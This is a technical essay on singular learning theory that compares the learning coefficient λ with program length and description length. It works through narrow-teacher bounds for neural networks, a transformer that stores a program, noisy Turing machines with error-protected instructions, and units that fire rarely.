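Suppose the teacher has three hidden units and the student has 100, and both have ten inputs, one output and no biases. The student computes the teacher's function if three of its units copy the teacher's 33 weights and the other 97 have outgoing weights of zero. The 970 incoming weights of those 97 units are free. So only 130 of the student's 1,100 weights need particular values, and p is at least Q^(−130). With 8-bit weights, −log₂ p is therefore at most 1,040 bits, compared with 264 bits for the teacher's weights and 8,800 for all the student's weights.

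The surplus units here are disconnected. With one output and real-valued weights, each would add 1/2 to λ, but here each takes one weight, or q bits.

In a deeper network, surplus units can also feed into other surplus units, and the weights of those connections are free. Only the connections from surplus units to useful ones have to be zero. Let t_l and h_l be the numbers of units in layer l of the teacher and the student, where layer 0 is the input and the last layer is the output. Each of the t_l useful units in layer l needs a particular bias and particular values for all its h_(l−1) incoming weights. Adding up the layers gives the theorem for ordinary networks:

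−log₂ p ≤ q · Σ t_l (h_(l−1) + 1).

Suppose the teacher and student each have ten inputs, one output and two hidden layers, with 50 units per hidden layer in the teacher and 1,000 in the student. Each surplus unit in the student's first hidden layer needs 50 weights set to zero, one for each useful unit in the second. The 950 surplus units in that layer need 47,500 zeros, about 15 times the teacher's parameter count.

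A scaling parameter for each unit removes most of these zeros. The unit multiplies its weighted sum by this parameter before it adds the bias. If the scaling parameter and the bias are both zero, the unit outputs σ(0), which the theorem assumes to be zero, as it is for tanh and ReLU. All the unit's incoming and outgoing weights are then free. A surplus unit therefore needs two zeros, however many useful units it feeds into, and the bound becomes

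−log₂ p ≤ q · Σ (t_l t_(l−1) + 2h_l).

| Network | Parameters | Parameters that need particular values | Bits with 8-bit parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 3,151 | 3,151 | 25,208 |
| Student | 1,013,001 | 51,601 | 412,808 |
| Student with scaling | 1,015,002 | 7,052 | 56,416 |

Without scaling, the number of parameters that need particular values is very roughly the geometric mean of the teacher's and student's parameter counts. With scaling, it is the teacher's count plus a term proportional to the student's width. Scaling helps only where a surplus unit feeds into more than two useful units, so it would not help in the first example.

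Both formulas give upper limits on the number of bits, because they count only one way to switch off a unit. For example, they leave out dead ReLU units, whose outgoing weights can take any value even without scaling.

### How many examples the student needs

Buzaglo and colleagues use p to work out how much data the student needs. Drawing random students until one labels all n training examples correctly is the same as drawing one network at random from the posterior.

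A student that computes the teacher's function always passes, and one turns up after about 1/p draws on average. A student that is wrong on more than a fraction r of all inputs passes n independent examples with probability at most (1 − r)^n, which is less than e^(−rn). The chance that a bad student passes before a good one turns up is therefore at most about e^(−rn)/p. To keep it below δ, we need

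n ≥ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / r.

The exact theorem has 3 ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), because the number of draws is itself random.

To reach an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, the 8-bit student in the table needs about 2.9 million examples without scaling and 391,000 with it. A bound based on all its parameters would require 56 million. The term ln(1/p) doesn't grow with n, unlike λ log n.

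The student's preference for narrow functions comes entirely from the free weights. Every setting has the same prior probability, so a learner that picked the most probable setting that fits the data would have no reason to prefer one fitting setting over another. Buzaglo and colleagues make the same point with padded text descriptions. If the prior is uniform over descriptions without padding, the preference for short ones disappears.

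The theorem helps only if a narrow teacher exists, and nobody knows whether one does for real data. A version for image networks shows roughly how narrow it would have to be. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has an error rate of about 30% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the bound to account for that error rate, there would have to be a teacher with one eighth of ResNet-18's width and about 241,000 parameters that labels every image correctly. Buzaglo and colleagues note that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST, a much simpler set of handwritten digits. Their bound for teachers that make mistakes is weaker, because the required n grows like 1/r² instead of 1/r.

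They also prove a version for networks with one hidden layer and real-valued weights, in which a margin replaces Q. The margin is an angle that measures how far the training inputs are from the points where the teacher's units change slope. For Gaussian inputs and a random teacher, it may shrink like 1/n. Each incoming weight of a useful unit then takes up to about log₂ n bits, so the bit count again depends on the amount of data.

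### A program stored in a transformer

In *Proof idea*, a post that preceded *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq replaces the narrow teacher with a program. The larger network is a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. It runs repeatedly, with each output fed back in as input. Some of its layers simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory, and the others store a program for that machine.

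A network can store the program using one ReLU unit per bit. A shorter program leaves some of these units unused. If an unused unit has a large negative bias, it is dead, and its other weights can vary without changing the network's output. Each unneeded bit therefore frees weights, just as it would leave room for padding in a file, so a uniform prior over the weights favours short programs.

Suppose that a program μ generated the data and that the transformer can represent μ exactly. Let P be the number of parameters needed to simulate the machine, and q the number of bits per parameter. D is the width of the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. In the comments on the post, Bushnaq gives a bound on how much the learner's total expected loss exceeds that of μ. In bits, it is

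excess loss over all data ≤ q·P + q·(9/2 + 5D/2)·C(μ) + constant.

The first term is the same for every μ and corresponds to the length of the simulator needed to change programming languages. The second grows with program length, much faster than in Claim 1, the bound for programs. With D = 100 and 8-bit parameters, each program bit adds 2,036 bits to the bound, compared with one bit in Claim 1. Bushnaq called his way of storing code "stupidly inefficient" and thought the factor in brackets could probably be reduced to 1, but had no proof.

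The unused storage units add a further cost, because their weights must not be large enough to overcome the negative bias. Suppose that keeping a unit dead takes c bits, that storing a program bit takes u bits, and that there is room for T program bits. A program of length C then takes

uC + c(T − C) = cT + (u − c)C

bits. The term cT is the same for every program but, unlike the marker in a padded file, it grows with the size of the store.

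This construction was a sketch. In December 2025, Bushnaq added a note to *Proof idea* that the post contains many mistakes and that a newer post supersedes it.

### A bound for any network, and two conjectures

Claim 4 of *From SLT to AIT* applies to real-valued parameters and doesn't require the network to simulate anything. Choose any setting w* and any tolerance ε. Consider all settings whose log₂-probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε for every possible input and label. Let B(w*, ε) be minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the prior's volume that these settings fill. Then the learner's total expected loss in bits satisfies

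total loss ≤ B(w*, ε) + nε + total expected loss of w*.

The proof follows that of Claim 1, but it keeps only the settings close to w* instead of the padded copies of one program. Each of these settings gives the n labels at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w* gives them, which produces the term nε.

The bound also holds when the inputs change after training, because B requires agreement on every input. A later version of *From SLT to AIT* notes that B should therefore be at least as large as −log₂ V(ε). If a unit is dead on the training distribution but fires on other inputs, its weights are free when computing V(ε) but not when computing B. B can be smaller if we can rule out some inputs, such as photographs above a certain brightness.

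Bushnaq asks whether B grows like λ′ log₂(1/ε) for some number λ′ analogous to λ. If it does, setting ε = 1/n gives a bound of about λ′ log₂ n plus the loss of w*.

Claim 4 says nothing about the length of programs. Bushnaq proposes two conjectures that would connect B with program length:

- Conjecture 1: a learner that averages over programs predicts nearly as well as any network setting w*. Its total loss is at most B(w*, ε), plus the length of a program that simulates the architecture, plus a small error per data point, plus the loss of w*.
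- Conjecture 2: a learner that averages over network parameters predicts nearly as well as any program μ* that runs within the time and memory limits. Its total loss is at most C(μ*), plus the number of bits needed to set up the universal machine in the network, plus nε, plus the loss of μ*.

If both were true, replacing programs with networks would make little more difference than changing the programming language. Bushnaq guesses that something like Conjecture 1 holds, because a program with enough time and memory can simulate any network to any precision. Troiani and Murfet proved a similar kind of result, an upper bound of nL + λ log n on code length.

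He thinks Conjecture 2 is false for networks in general, because his definition of an architecture is broad enough to include families of polynomials, which can't simulate a universal machine. He originally thought that being able to simulate one would be enough for the conjecture to hold. Recurrent networks can do this, and so can transformers that write out intermediate steps. But when he tried to prove the conjecture for such transformers, he kept getting factors larger than 1 in front of C(μ*). He explains in a comment on *From SLT to AIT* that the weights and biases of dead storage units can't take arbitrary values, which a factor of 1 would require.

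### Program length as an upper limit on λ

*Proof idea* originally described λ as "(sort of)" Kolmogorov complexity for recurrent networks and transformers. Daniel Murfet objected that complexity enters Solomonoff induction and singular learning theory in different ways. For a countable set of predictors, program length matters only because Solomonoff's prior gives longer programs less weight. With continuous parameters, the prior density at the solution affects only a term that stays constant as n grows, so even a prior that penalised complexity would not change the main term, λ log n.

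Bushnaq replied that his construction doesn't need such a prior. The prior over weights is uniform, and the preference for short programs comes from the weights they leave free. Murfet then asked where n was in the bound. With finite precision, n doesn't appear. For real-valued parameters, Bushnaq expected that (log n)/2 would take the place of q, which would give

λ ≤ ½·P + ½·(9/2 + 5D/2)·C(μ).

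With n data points, a used parameter takes about ½ log₂ n bits if it is continuous and q bits if it has finite precision. These are equal at n = 2^(2q), which is about 65,000 for 8-bit parameters and four billion for 16-bit ones. With far fewer data points, the learner can't distinguish neighbouring values, so the theory for continuous parameters applies. Murfet compares this to describing sound in a solid without mentioning atoms. With far more data points, the parameter still takes only q bits.

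Murfet concluded that the construction shows only that λ is at most about the length of the program, and Bushnaq agreed that his original wording was misleading. The transformer may be able to make the same predictions with fewer used parameters than it needs to simulate a machine and store a program. Bushnaq had expected a similarity to the case of two universal machines, where the shortest program for one usually works more directly than by simulating the other. Murfet and two co-authors had earlier proved the same kind of upper bound for Turing machines, and Murfet expected λ to fall below the number of bits used when a program corrects its own errors.

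### Many bits in one parameter

Murfet also gives a bound in the other direction, on description length in terms of λ. Suppose we have a setting w₀ with excess loss at most ε and want a setting w₁ with excess loss at most η. Halving the tolerance log₂(ε/η) times gets us there, and each halving takes about λ bits. Hence, approximately,

C(w₁ given w₀) ≤ λ log₂(ε/η).

If λ = 5, reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.000001 takes 13.3 halvings and about 66 bits. This count excludes the bits needed to describe w₀, which may be far more numerous.

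An extreme example is a network with a single parameter w between 0 and 1 that answers input k with the kth binary digit of w. With 1,000 possible inputs, w can store any table of 1,000 bits, and most such tables have no program much shorter than 1,000 bits. The values of w that reproduce a given table form an interval of length 2^(−1000). Changing w within this interval doesn't change the network's answers, so λ is 0.

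This network's output jumps as w changes, so K isn't analytic. In an analytic model with one parameter, λ is at most 1/2, but K can rise extremely steeply. If K(w) = A(w − w*)² and w ranges from −1 to 1, the fraction of settings with K ≤ ε is √(ε/A), which takes

½ log₂(1/ε) + ½ log₂ A

bits. If A is 2^2000, the second term is 1,000 bits. At a million data points, the solution then takes 1,010 bits, of which λ log₂ n accounts for only 10. A solution with few used parameters can therefore need a long program, because λ ignores the constant term, which can contain any amount of information.

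Finite precision limits this effect, since a q-bit parameter can store at most q bits. Bushnaq at first expected to store several program bits per used parameter in the transformer construction, but found this harder than he had thought.

### Simplicity relative to an architecture

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse argues that a low λ doesn't make a function simple. The same function can have a high λ in one architecture and a low λ in another, so the theory can't explain why neural networks in particular generalise well, meaning that they make good predictions on new data. His example is a model with 15 parameters that computes

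f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

Skalse claims that this model favours x⁴ over simpler functions because the five parameters in the last term can vary in many ways without changing their product.

The example doesn't work as he describes. If the inputs vary continuously, K is quadratic in the errors of the five coefficients. Each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ, whether its correct value is zero or not, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial. The multiplicity m does differ between polynomials. A product of j parameters adds j − 1 to m if it has to be zero, and nothing if it has to be 1. This gives m = 11 for the constant function 1 and m = 7 for x⁴. With enough data, the model therefore favours the constant function over x⁴, by a factor that grows like (log n)⁴.

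Other models, such as Furman and Lau's combination of the identity function and a random lookup table, do reverse the order. Murfet accepted the general point and replied that Kolmogorov complexity and λ are different notions. λ measures how many bits it takes to refine a nearly correct setting in a particular model, and the model's design can make that number small even for a complicated function.

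Skalse also wrote that singular learning theory leaves out the prior and the map from parameters to functions. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, answered that λ depends on both by definition. That is true, but the general theorems don't establish which maps give a low λ to the functions that people consider simple.

Another commenter pointed out that Kolmogorov complexity also depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, and conjectured that the values of λ in different architectures are related in a similar way. The linear networks show that any such relation must be looser, because the effect of changing the architecture grows with log n.

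Murfet and Skalse eventually agreed on much of this. Murfet thought singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with surplus parameters can generalise at all, but said it was far from explaining why neural networks do so on real data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

Skalse's own explanation is that a random network computes a function f with probability of roughly 2^(−C(f)). A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* derived one half of this for any architecture with a short description. If weights and inputs have finite precision, a program can describe f by first describing the architecture and then using a code that gives shorter code words to functions with more settings. Therefore

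C(f) ≤ −log₂(fraction of settings that compute f) + length of the architecture's description + constant.

So a complicated function can't fill a large share of the parameter space. This holds for the one-parameter network, in which a table of 1,000 bits has λ = 0 but fills only a fraction 2^(−1000) of the settings. But the inequality applies to polynomials too, so it can't explain why neural networks do better than polynomials. It also allows a simple function to have a tiny share.

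The narrow-teacher theorem guarantees a large share to functions that a narrow network can compute. Another commenter had made a similar argument with λ. If a network with three hidden units generated the data, a network with four has families of perfect solutions and therefore a lower λ than if the data required all four units. Skalse asked whether this assumes that the preferences of neural networks match the real world. The commenter replied that it assumes only that smaller networks better match the process that generates real data. Neither the theorem nor λ can show whether that assumption is true.

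## A Turing machine with unused and error-protected instructions

Programs are discrete, so the learning coefficient λ isn't defined for a program's text alone. In *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) place ordinary programs in a continuous space by letting the computer misread each instruction with some probability. One can then measure the volume of good settings around each program. Instructions that never run behave much like padding. Even an essential instruction can add less to λ than an ordinary used parameter.

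### Reading errors in an instruction table

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite set of internal states. Its program is a table with one row for each combination of symbol and state. Each row gives the symbol to write, the next state, and whether the head moves left, moves right or stays.

The standard example is a machine for detectA, the task of accepting a string of As and Bs if it contains at least one A. The machine starts on the first letter in the state "reject".

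| State | Symbol read | Next state | Move | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reject | blank | reject | stay | blank |
| reject | A | accept | stay | A |
| reject | B | reject | right | B |
| accept | blank | accept | stay | blank |
| accept | A | accept | stay | A |
| accept | B | accept | stay | B |

It moves right over the Bs until it finds an A, then accepts and stays there.

Let Σ be the set of symbols and Q the set of states, with sizes |Σ| and |Q|. A noisy code has the same table, but with a probability distribution in place of each entry in the last three columns. A distribution over |Σ| symbols takes |Σ| − 1 numbers to specify, one over |Q| states takes |Q| − 1, and one over three moves takes 2. Each row therefore has |Σ| + |Q| parameters, and the whole table has

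|Σ| · |Q| · (|Σ| + |Q|).

For detectA, with three symbols and two states, this is 30.

A second machine, which can simulate any table of this size, runs the noisy code for a fixed number of steps and outputs the final state. It draws a new sample every time it reads an entry. If it uses an earlier result twice, it recomputes that result from new samples.

Near an ordinary program, each parameter is the probability of one misreading, such as "stay" in place of "right". All these probabilities are zero at the program, and none can be negative, so the program is at a corner of the parameter space.

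### One half or one

Suppose that the machine consults an entry once, that it misreads the entry with probability w, and that every misreading leads to a wrong answer. The right answer then has probability 1 − w, and the excess loss is

K(w) = −log(1 − w) ≈ w.

So K ≤ ε allows w only up to about ε, not √ε, and λ is 1 instead of 1/2. A neural network's weights can usually move in both directions from a perfect solution, so a smooth K can't start with a linear term, which would make K negative in one direction. But a misreading probability can only increase from zero, so K can start with a linear term.

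Clift and colleagues bound λ using the standard rule that it is at most half the number of parameters that have to be fixed. They also prove that if the correct answers are deterministic and the inputs are drawn uniformly from a finite set, all perfect solutions lie on the boundary of the parameter space, where the factor of one half is not guaranteed.

Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, get the factor back by adding a little randomness to the answers. (They are also the authors of the upper bound on code length in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*.) With a small probability μ, a coin toss replaces the answer, both in the data and in the model. Even a perfect program then gives the wrong answer with probability μ/2, and a misreading only makes a possible outcome slightly more likely. For w much smaller than μ,

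K(w) ≈ w²/μ,

which gives λ = 1/2. In general, if p is the probability that misreadings lead to a wrong answer on a given input, K in the smoothed model behaves like the average of p² over the inputs.

The one half applies only when there is enough data to reveal the randomness, so n must be much larger than 1/μ. Murfet and Troiani suggest that μ could be so small that an experiment would probably never detect it. If μ is one in a billion, a million data points will almost certainly contain no random errors. The posterior then falls off like e^(−nw), and a used parameter takes about 20 bits instead of 10.

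### Rows that the machine never reaches

Theorem 4.1 of Clift and colleagues links λ to the size of a program. It gives

λ ≤ ½ · (|Σ| + |Q|) · (size of the smallest table that solves the task),

where the size of a table is the number of symbols times the number of states that the machine uses. They call this size the Kolmogorov complexity of the task, although it counts rows and not bits.

In the smoothed model, the proof needs only a volume estimate. Take the machine with the smallest table, and let k be the total number of parameters in its rows, with |Σ| + |Q| parameters per row. If all k misreading probabilities are zero, the machine never uses any other row, so p = 0 whatever the other rows contain. Since p is a polynomial in the parameters, it is at most a constant times the sum of the k probabilities. So K ≤ ε whenever each of these probabilities is below a constant times √ε. These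 settings fill a fraction of the space proportional to ε^(k/2), so λ ≤ k/2. Without smoothing, each probability has to be below a constant times ε, and the same argument gives only λ ≤ k.

A one-step task shows that the theorem can fail without smoothing. Suppose the input is A or B, each with probability one half, the correct final state is always the starting state, and Q has 20 states. Each letter then has 19 wrong next states, and the probabilities of all 19 must be small. This gives λ = 38 without smoothing and λ = 19 with it. The smallest table has one state and three symbols, counting the blank, so the theorem's limit is ½ · 23 · 3 = 34.5, which λ exceeds only without smoothing.

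In this task, λ also depends on the number of states in Q. If Q had only two states, each letter would have one possible misreading, and λ in the smoothed model would be 1. With 20 states, λ is 19, although the machine does exactly the same thing. Naming a state in a text file takes 1 bit if there are two states and 4.3 bits if there are 20. λ grows much faster than the text because a noisy code has a separate parameter for every wrong state.

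Enlarging the container therefore adds rows that the machine never reaches, which, like padding, add nothing to the theorem's bound. But it also adds possible misreadings to every row that the machine uses, whereas lengthening a padded file leaves the number of live bits unchanged.

Even the unreached rows differ slightly from padding. The detectA machine stops on an A when it accepts, so it never reaches the row for B and "accept". But if it mistakenly writes a B over the A, it consults that row in the next step, and if it then misreads "accept" as "reject", the answer is wrong. The probability of this is proportional to the product of the two error probabilities, a and b, so their contribution to K has the form a²b². By the product rule, the pair adds 1/2 to λ. The proof of the theorem counts the written symbol as used and the unreached row as free, but the reverse would work equally well.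 This choice doesn't arise in a padded file, because the live bits of a working program are exactly right and the machine can't reach the padding.

The simulating machine also matters, because it determines when each entry is read and what happens when one is misread. Murfet and Troiani describe a universal machine with built-in shortcuts, which recognises part of a program and looks up the result instead of running that part. The internal structure of the skipped part then has no effect on λ. A theorem limits how much the choice of machine can change program length, but Murfet and Troiani know of no such theorem for λ and find it unclear what one could state.

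### Estimates for two small tasks

Clift and colleagues estimated λ for detectA and for a second task, parityCheck, which is to accept strings with equal numbers of As and Bs. Their parityCheck machine has four symbols and six states, so it has 240 parameters. It repeatedly crosses out one A and one B, and accepts the string if no letters are left.

They used the unsmoothed model with a uniform prior. They divided each data point's log-probability by a temperature T and used a sampling algorithm to draw noisy codes from the resulting posterior. The average total loss of these samples grows roughly in proportion to T, with slope λ, so they measured the loss at five temperatures and fitted a line to estimate λ.

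| Setting or result | detectA | parityCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 | 240 |
| λ if no parameter were degenerate | 15 | 120 |
| Shortest strings | 4 | 1 |
| Longest strings | 7, 8, 9 or 10 | 5, 6 or 7 |
| Data points | 200 | 100 |
| Steps of the machine | 10 | 42 |
| Samples | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Data sets | 4 | 3 |
| Central temperature | log 500 or log 1000 | log 300 |
| Estimates of λ | 3.2 to 8.1 | 3.9 to 4.4 |

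The estimates are far below half the number of parameters, but Theorem 4.1 doesn't explain why. A machine for detectA needs both states and all three symbols, because on a string without an A the head runs past the end and reads a blank. Its smallest table is therefore the whole table, and the theorem's limit is 15. The parityCheck machine also uses its whole table, so its limit is 120.

For detectA, Clift and colleagues used a family of perfect solutions in which 14 of the 30 parameters vary. This shows that there are at least 14 degrees of freedom, so the one-half rule gives λ ≤ (30 − 14)/2 = 8.

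Going through the table entry by entry frees more parameters. If the head moves right on blanks as well as on Bs during the search, it never returns to a square while searching, so what it writes makes no difference. Once the machine has accepted, it only has to stay in "accept", wherever the head goes. The entries that matter are the next state in all six rows, with one parameter each, and the move in the two rows where the machine keeps searching, with two each. That makes ten used parameters and 20 free ones, so λ is at most 5 with smoothing. Without smoothing, the volume argument gives a bound of 10 for this family and 16 for the family with 14 free parameters. All the estimates are below 10.

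These estimates are rough, however. For detectA the standard deviations range from 1.0 to 3.5, and Clift and colleagues point out that accurate values would require much longer runs. I also question whether the sampler stayed near perfect solutions.

When parityCheck uses strings of one to five letters, 17.5% of them are balanced. A noisy code can ignore its input and accept with probability 0.175, which gives an excess loss of about 0.46 per data point. At a temperature of log 300 ≈ 5.7, the 100 data points count for only about 18, so the total excess loss is about 8. By the free energy formula, the sampler should then land near this code more often than near any perfect solution whose λ is larger by about 3 or more. An estimate of λ near 4 may therefore describe codes that ignore their input.

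Something similar may have happened with detectA. When the maximum string length rose from seven letters to ten, the estimates fell from 8.1 and 6.5 at the two temperatures to 3.2 and 3.4. The share of strings without an A also fell, from 2.9% to 1.8%, so always accepting became a better guess. Clift and colleagues call such traps "siren minima", regions of imperfect codes where a small λ makes up for the higher loss when data are limited.

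### An entry that the machine reads three times

A program can protect itself against misreadings. Suppose it stores a bit once, reads it three times and goes by the majority. If each reading is wrong with probability w, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3w²(1 − w) + w³ = 3w² − 2w³.

In the smoothed model, K behaves like the square of this, so for small w it is proportional to w⁴ and λ is 1/4. The bit is as essential as before, but the program tolerates a much larger chance of misreading it.

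More readings reduce λ further. If the program still gives the right answer after any s misreadings of an entry with one possible error, every term in p contains at least s + 1 factors of w. The lowest power in p² is then at least 2s + 2, so

λ ≤ 1/(2s + 2).

Each coefficient of p² is a sum of products of two coefficients of p, and for all powers up to w^(s+1), at least one factor in every product is zero. This gives a crude bound of 1/(s + 2). However, a product is nonzero only if both factors are nonzero, which rules out all powers below w^(2s+2). For the majority vote with three readings, s = 1, so the crude bound is 1/3, while the true value is 1/4.

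Murfet and Troiani prove the sharper bound for any number of parameters. They choose a set of d possible misreadings and assume that no others occur. If the machine gives the right answer despite any C of these misreadings in total, λ for the restricted model is at most d/(2(C + 1)). With d = 1 and C = s, the bound is 1/(2s + 2).

Storing three copies of the bit and reading each of them once has a different effect. The copies have separate misreading probabilities w₁, w₂ and w₃, and the majority is wrong with probability of about

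w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃.

For K ≤ ε, this sum has to be below about √ε. This holds if all three probabilities are below about ε^(1/4), which is true for a fraction ε^(3/4) of the settings. It also holds if one copy's probability is unrestricted and the other two are each below about √ε, but that is true for a fraction of only ε. The first fraction is larger when ε is small, so λ is 3/4.

| How the program handles the bit | Probability of a wrong answer | λ | Bits at a million data points |
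|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, read once | w | 1/2 | 10 |
| One copy, read three times | about 3w² | 1/4 | 5 |
| One copy, read five times | about 10w³ | 1/6 | 3.3 |
| Three copies, each read once | about w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃ | 3/4 | 15 |

Each of the three copies adds only 1/4, but together they add more than a single unprotected bit. Bayesian learning therefore favours rereading one copy over storing several. Program length also counts three copies as more than one, but it gives no credit for rereading, since a live bit counts as one bit however often the program checks it. (Without smoothing, every λ in the table doubles.)

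The table leaves out the instructions that carry out the vote. A routine with 100 used parameters adds 50 to λ, and each bit it protects lowers λ by 1/4, so it reduces λ overall only if it protects more than 200 bits. If the machine misreads the state it should enter in the last step, no later step can correct the error. Murfet and Troiani therefore restrict their bound to a chosen set of misreadings, and they don't claim that adding error correction lowers λ for the full model.

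The detectA machine has some protection without any voting routine. When it first reads an A, it should enter "accept". If it misreads this entry and remains in "reject", it is still on the A and can try again in the next step. Murfet and Troiani ran the machine for two steps on all strings of one or two letters. A single misreading of this entry did not affect the answer on A, AB or AA, but caused a wrong answer on BA, where the machine doesn't reach the A until the last step. So whether an entry is protected depends on the data and the number of steps. If the machine had time for a second try on every string, the entry would add at most 1/4 to λ.

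### Misreadings that affect the same inputs

To see how instructions work together, Murfet and Troiani define an influence function for each possible misreading. For misreading i and input x, the influence gᵢ(x) is the number of occasions during the run on which this misreading, as the only error, would make the answer wrong. For small misreading probabilities wᵢ, the probability of a wrong answer on x is then approximately

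p(x) ≈ g₁(x)w₁ + g₂(x)w₂ + … + g_d(x)w_d.

The second derivative of the average of p² with respect to wᵢ and wⱼ is twice the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over the inputs. It is zero if no input is sensitive to both misreadings. For example, a program might sort its inputs into two kinds and then process each kind with separate rows of the table. The matrix of second derivatives then has blocks of zeros for pairs that combine a table row from one set with a table row from the other, so the geometry reflects the program's branching.

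For detectA with two steps, 24 of the 30 influence functions are zero on all six strings. The other six belong to the misreadings that can spoil an answer on their own:

| Entry | Misread as | Strings affected |
|---|---|---|
| blank, reject: next state "reject" | accept | B |
| A, reject: next state "accept" | reject | BA |
| A, accept: next state "accept" | reject | A, AB, AA |
| B, reject: next state "reject" | accept | B, BA, BB |
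| B, reject: move "right" | stay | BA |
| B, reject: move "right" | left | BA |

Three of the six misreadings affect only BA. To accept this string, the machine must move off the B and then enter "accept" on the A, and each of the three prevents one of these steps. Their influence functions are multiples of one another, with a value on BA of 2 for misreading "right" as "stay" and 1 for each of the other two. The six functions therefore span only four dimensions, and the matrix of second derivatives has rank 4.

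In a neural network, such a dependence would suggest that parameters can compensate for each other. To first order, p(BA) doesn't change if the probability of reading "stay" for "right" rises and the probability of reading "reject" for "accept" falls by twice as much. But both probabilities are zero at the program itself, so neither can fall. Murfet and Troiani note that this direction and the other zero-curvature direction among the six parameters both point out of the space of noisy codes. They still regard both as a sign of how the two instructions work together.

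The dependence therefore doesn't lower λ. All the influences and probabilities are nonnegative, so errors can't cancel. For K to be at most ε, each of the six probabilities must be below a constant times √ε, however similar their effects are. That gives λ ≥ 6/2 = 3 in the smoothed model, whereas half the rank of the matrix is 2.

The other 24 misreadings cause a wrong answer only in combination with another misreading. If their probabilities are all below about ε^(1/4) and those of the six are below about √ε, then K is at most a constant times ε. So the 24 add at most 24/4 = 6 to λ, which agrees with the bound Murfet and Troiani calculate for them. λ for the whole program is therefore between 3 and 9.

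## A unit that fires rarely or contributes little

In the smoothed Turing machine, a misreading that can cause a wrong answer on only one string still adds one half to λ. Each weight of a hidden unit that fires on one input in 10,000 also adds one half, although at realistic amounts of data these weights take far fewer bits than ordinary weights.

### A weight that matters on one input in 10,000

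Suppose a ReLU unit fires on a fraction ρ of the inputs and has an outgoing weight of about 1. If one of its incoming weights is off by w, the output changes only when the unit fires. K is an average over all inputs, so up to a constant factor

K(w) = ρw²,

compared with w² for a unit that always fires. With n data points the tolerance is about 1/n, so w has to lie between −1/√(nρ) and 1/√(nρ). If w can range from −1 to 1, this takes

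½ log₂(nρ) bits.

The product nρ is the expected number of data points on which the unit fires, so the weight takes as many bits as an ordinary weight would if those were the only data. With ρ = 1/10,000 and a million data points, nρ is 100, and the weight takes 3.3 bits instead of 10.

If nρ is below 1, every value of w is within the tolerance and the weight takes almost no bits, provided that changing it doesn't make the unit fire on common inputs. That is a safe assumption if, for example, the weight multiplies an input number that is zero in all but one case in 10,000. Otherwise the incoming weights and the bias have to stay in a region that keeps the unit silent on common inputs, which takes a fixed number of bits, as for a dead unit.

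λ is 1/2 for every positive ρ because ρ, like any difference in curvature, changes the volume only by a constant factor. The discount of ½ log₂(1/ρ), here 6.6 bits, is part of the constant. In the theorem of Urdshals and colleagues on two-part codes, it belongs to the remainder that stays bounded as n grows. It can still be large, since a network with a million such weights would have a discount of 6.6 million bits.

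LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, include this constant in the free energy of an ordinary model with d parameters. The complexity term is (d/2) log(n/n₀), where n₀ is a critical sample size that depends on the model and the prior. For the rare weight, n₀ is 1/ρ, or 10,000.

They also define a learning capacity, which measures how quickly predictions improve as data accumulate. For large n it equals λ. In their example of a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a normal prior, each parameter contributes

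½ / (1 + n₀/n)².

With n₀ = 10,000, this is 0.004 at a thousand data points, 0.125 at ten thousand and 0.49 at a million. At a million, each further doubling of the data therefore adds almost the full half bit, even though the weight's total so far is only a third of the usual number of bits.

A low learning capacity can also come from true degeneracy. LaMont and Wiggins computed the learning capacity of a three-parameter mixture of two exponential distributions with 100 observations. It was 1.5, one half per parameter, when both components were equally common, but 0.61 when one component had zero weight. A single sample size isn't enough to tell whether a parameter is free or the data are too few to constrain it. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (*Learning Capacity*, 2023) found that the learning capacity of many deep networks is a tiny fraction of their parameter count. They also found that it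 depends on the sample size but levels off when samples are very small or very large.

If weights have finite precision, the learning capacity eventually falls back to zero, because the data single out one value for each weight. With 8-bit weights, this takes 65,000 data points for an ordinary weight and about 655 million for a weight in the rarely firing unit.

### A frequent unit with a small outgoing weight

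A unit can also fire on every input but contribute little. If its outgoing weight is a, an error of w in an incoming weight changes the output by about aw, so K behaves like a²w². When a = 0.01, a² is 1/10,000, and the incoming weight again takes 3.3 bits with a million data points.

If a unit always fires but has a small outgoing weight, only its incoming weights need fewer bits. The outgoing weight needs the usual number, because an error in it is multiplied by the unit's full activity. If a unit rarely fires, all its weights need fewer bits, because they matter only when it fires. A useful unit with ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight has eleven used parameters, which normally take 110 bits in total at a million data points. They take 37 bits if the unit fires on one input in 10,000, and 43 bits if it always fires but has an outgoing weight of 0.01.

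The two effects combine. For a unit that fires this rarely and contributes this little, an incoming weight w has K = w²/10⁸, and a million data points don't constrain that weight at all.

### When Bayesian learning drops the unit

A solution without the unit has a higher loss but fewer used parameters. Suppose the rare ReLU unit contributes about 1 to the output when it fires. With Gaussian noise of unit variance, leaving it out then increases the loss by 0.5 on each of those inputs, or 0.5nρ in total. If the unit is dead instead, the free energy falls by about (11/2) log(nρ). (Both versions have to stay silent on common inputs, so the cost of that roughly cancels.)

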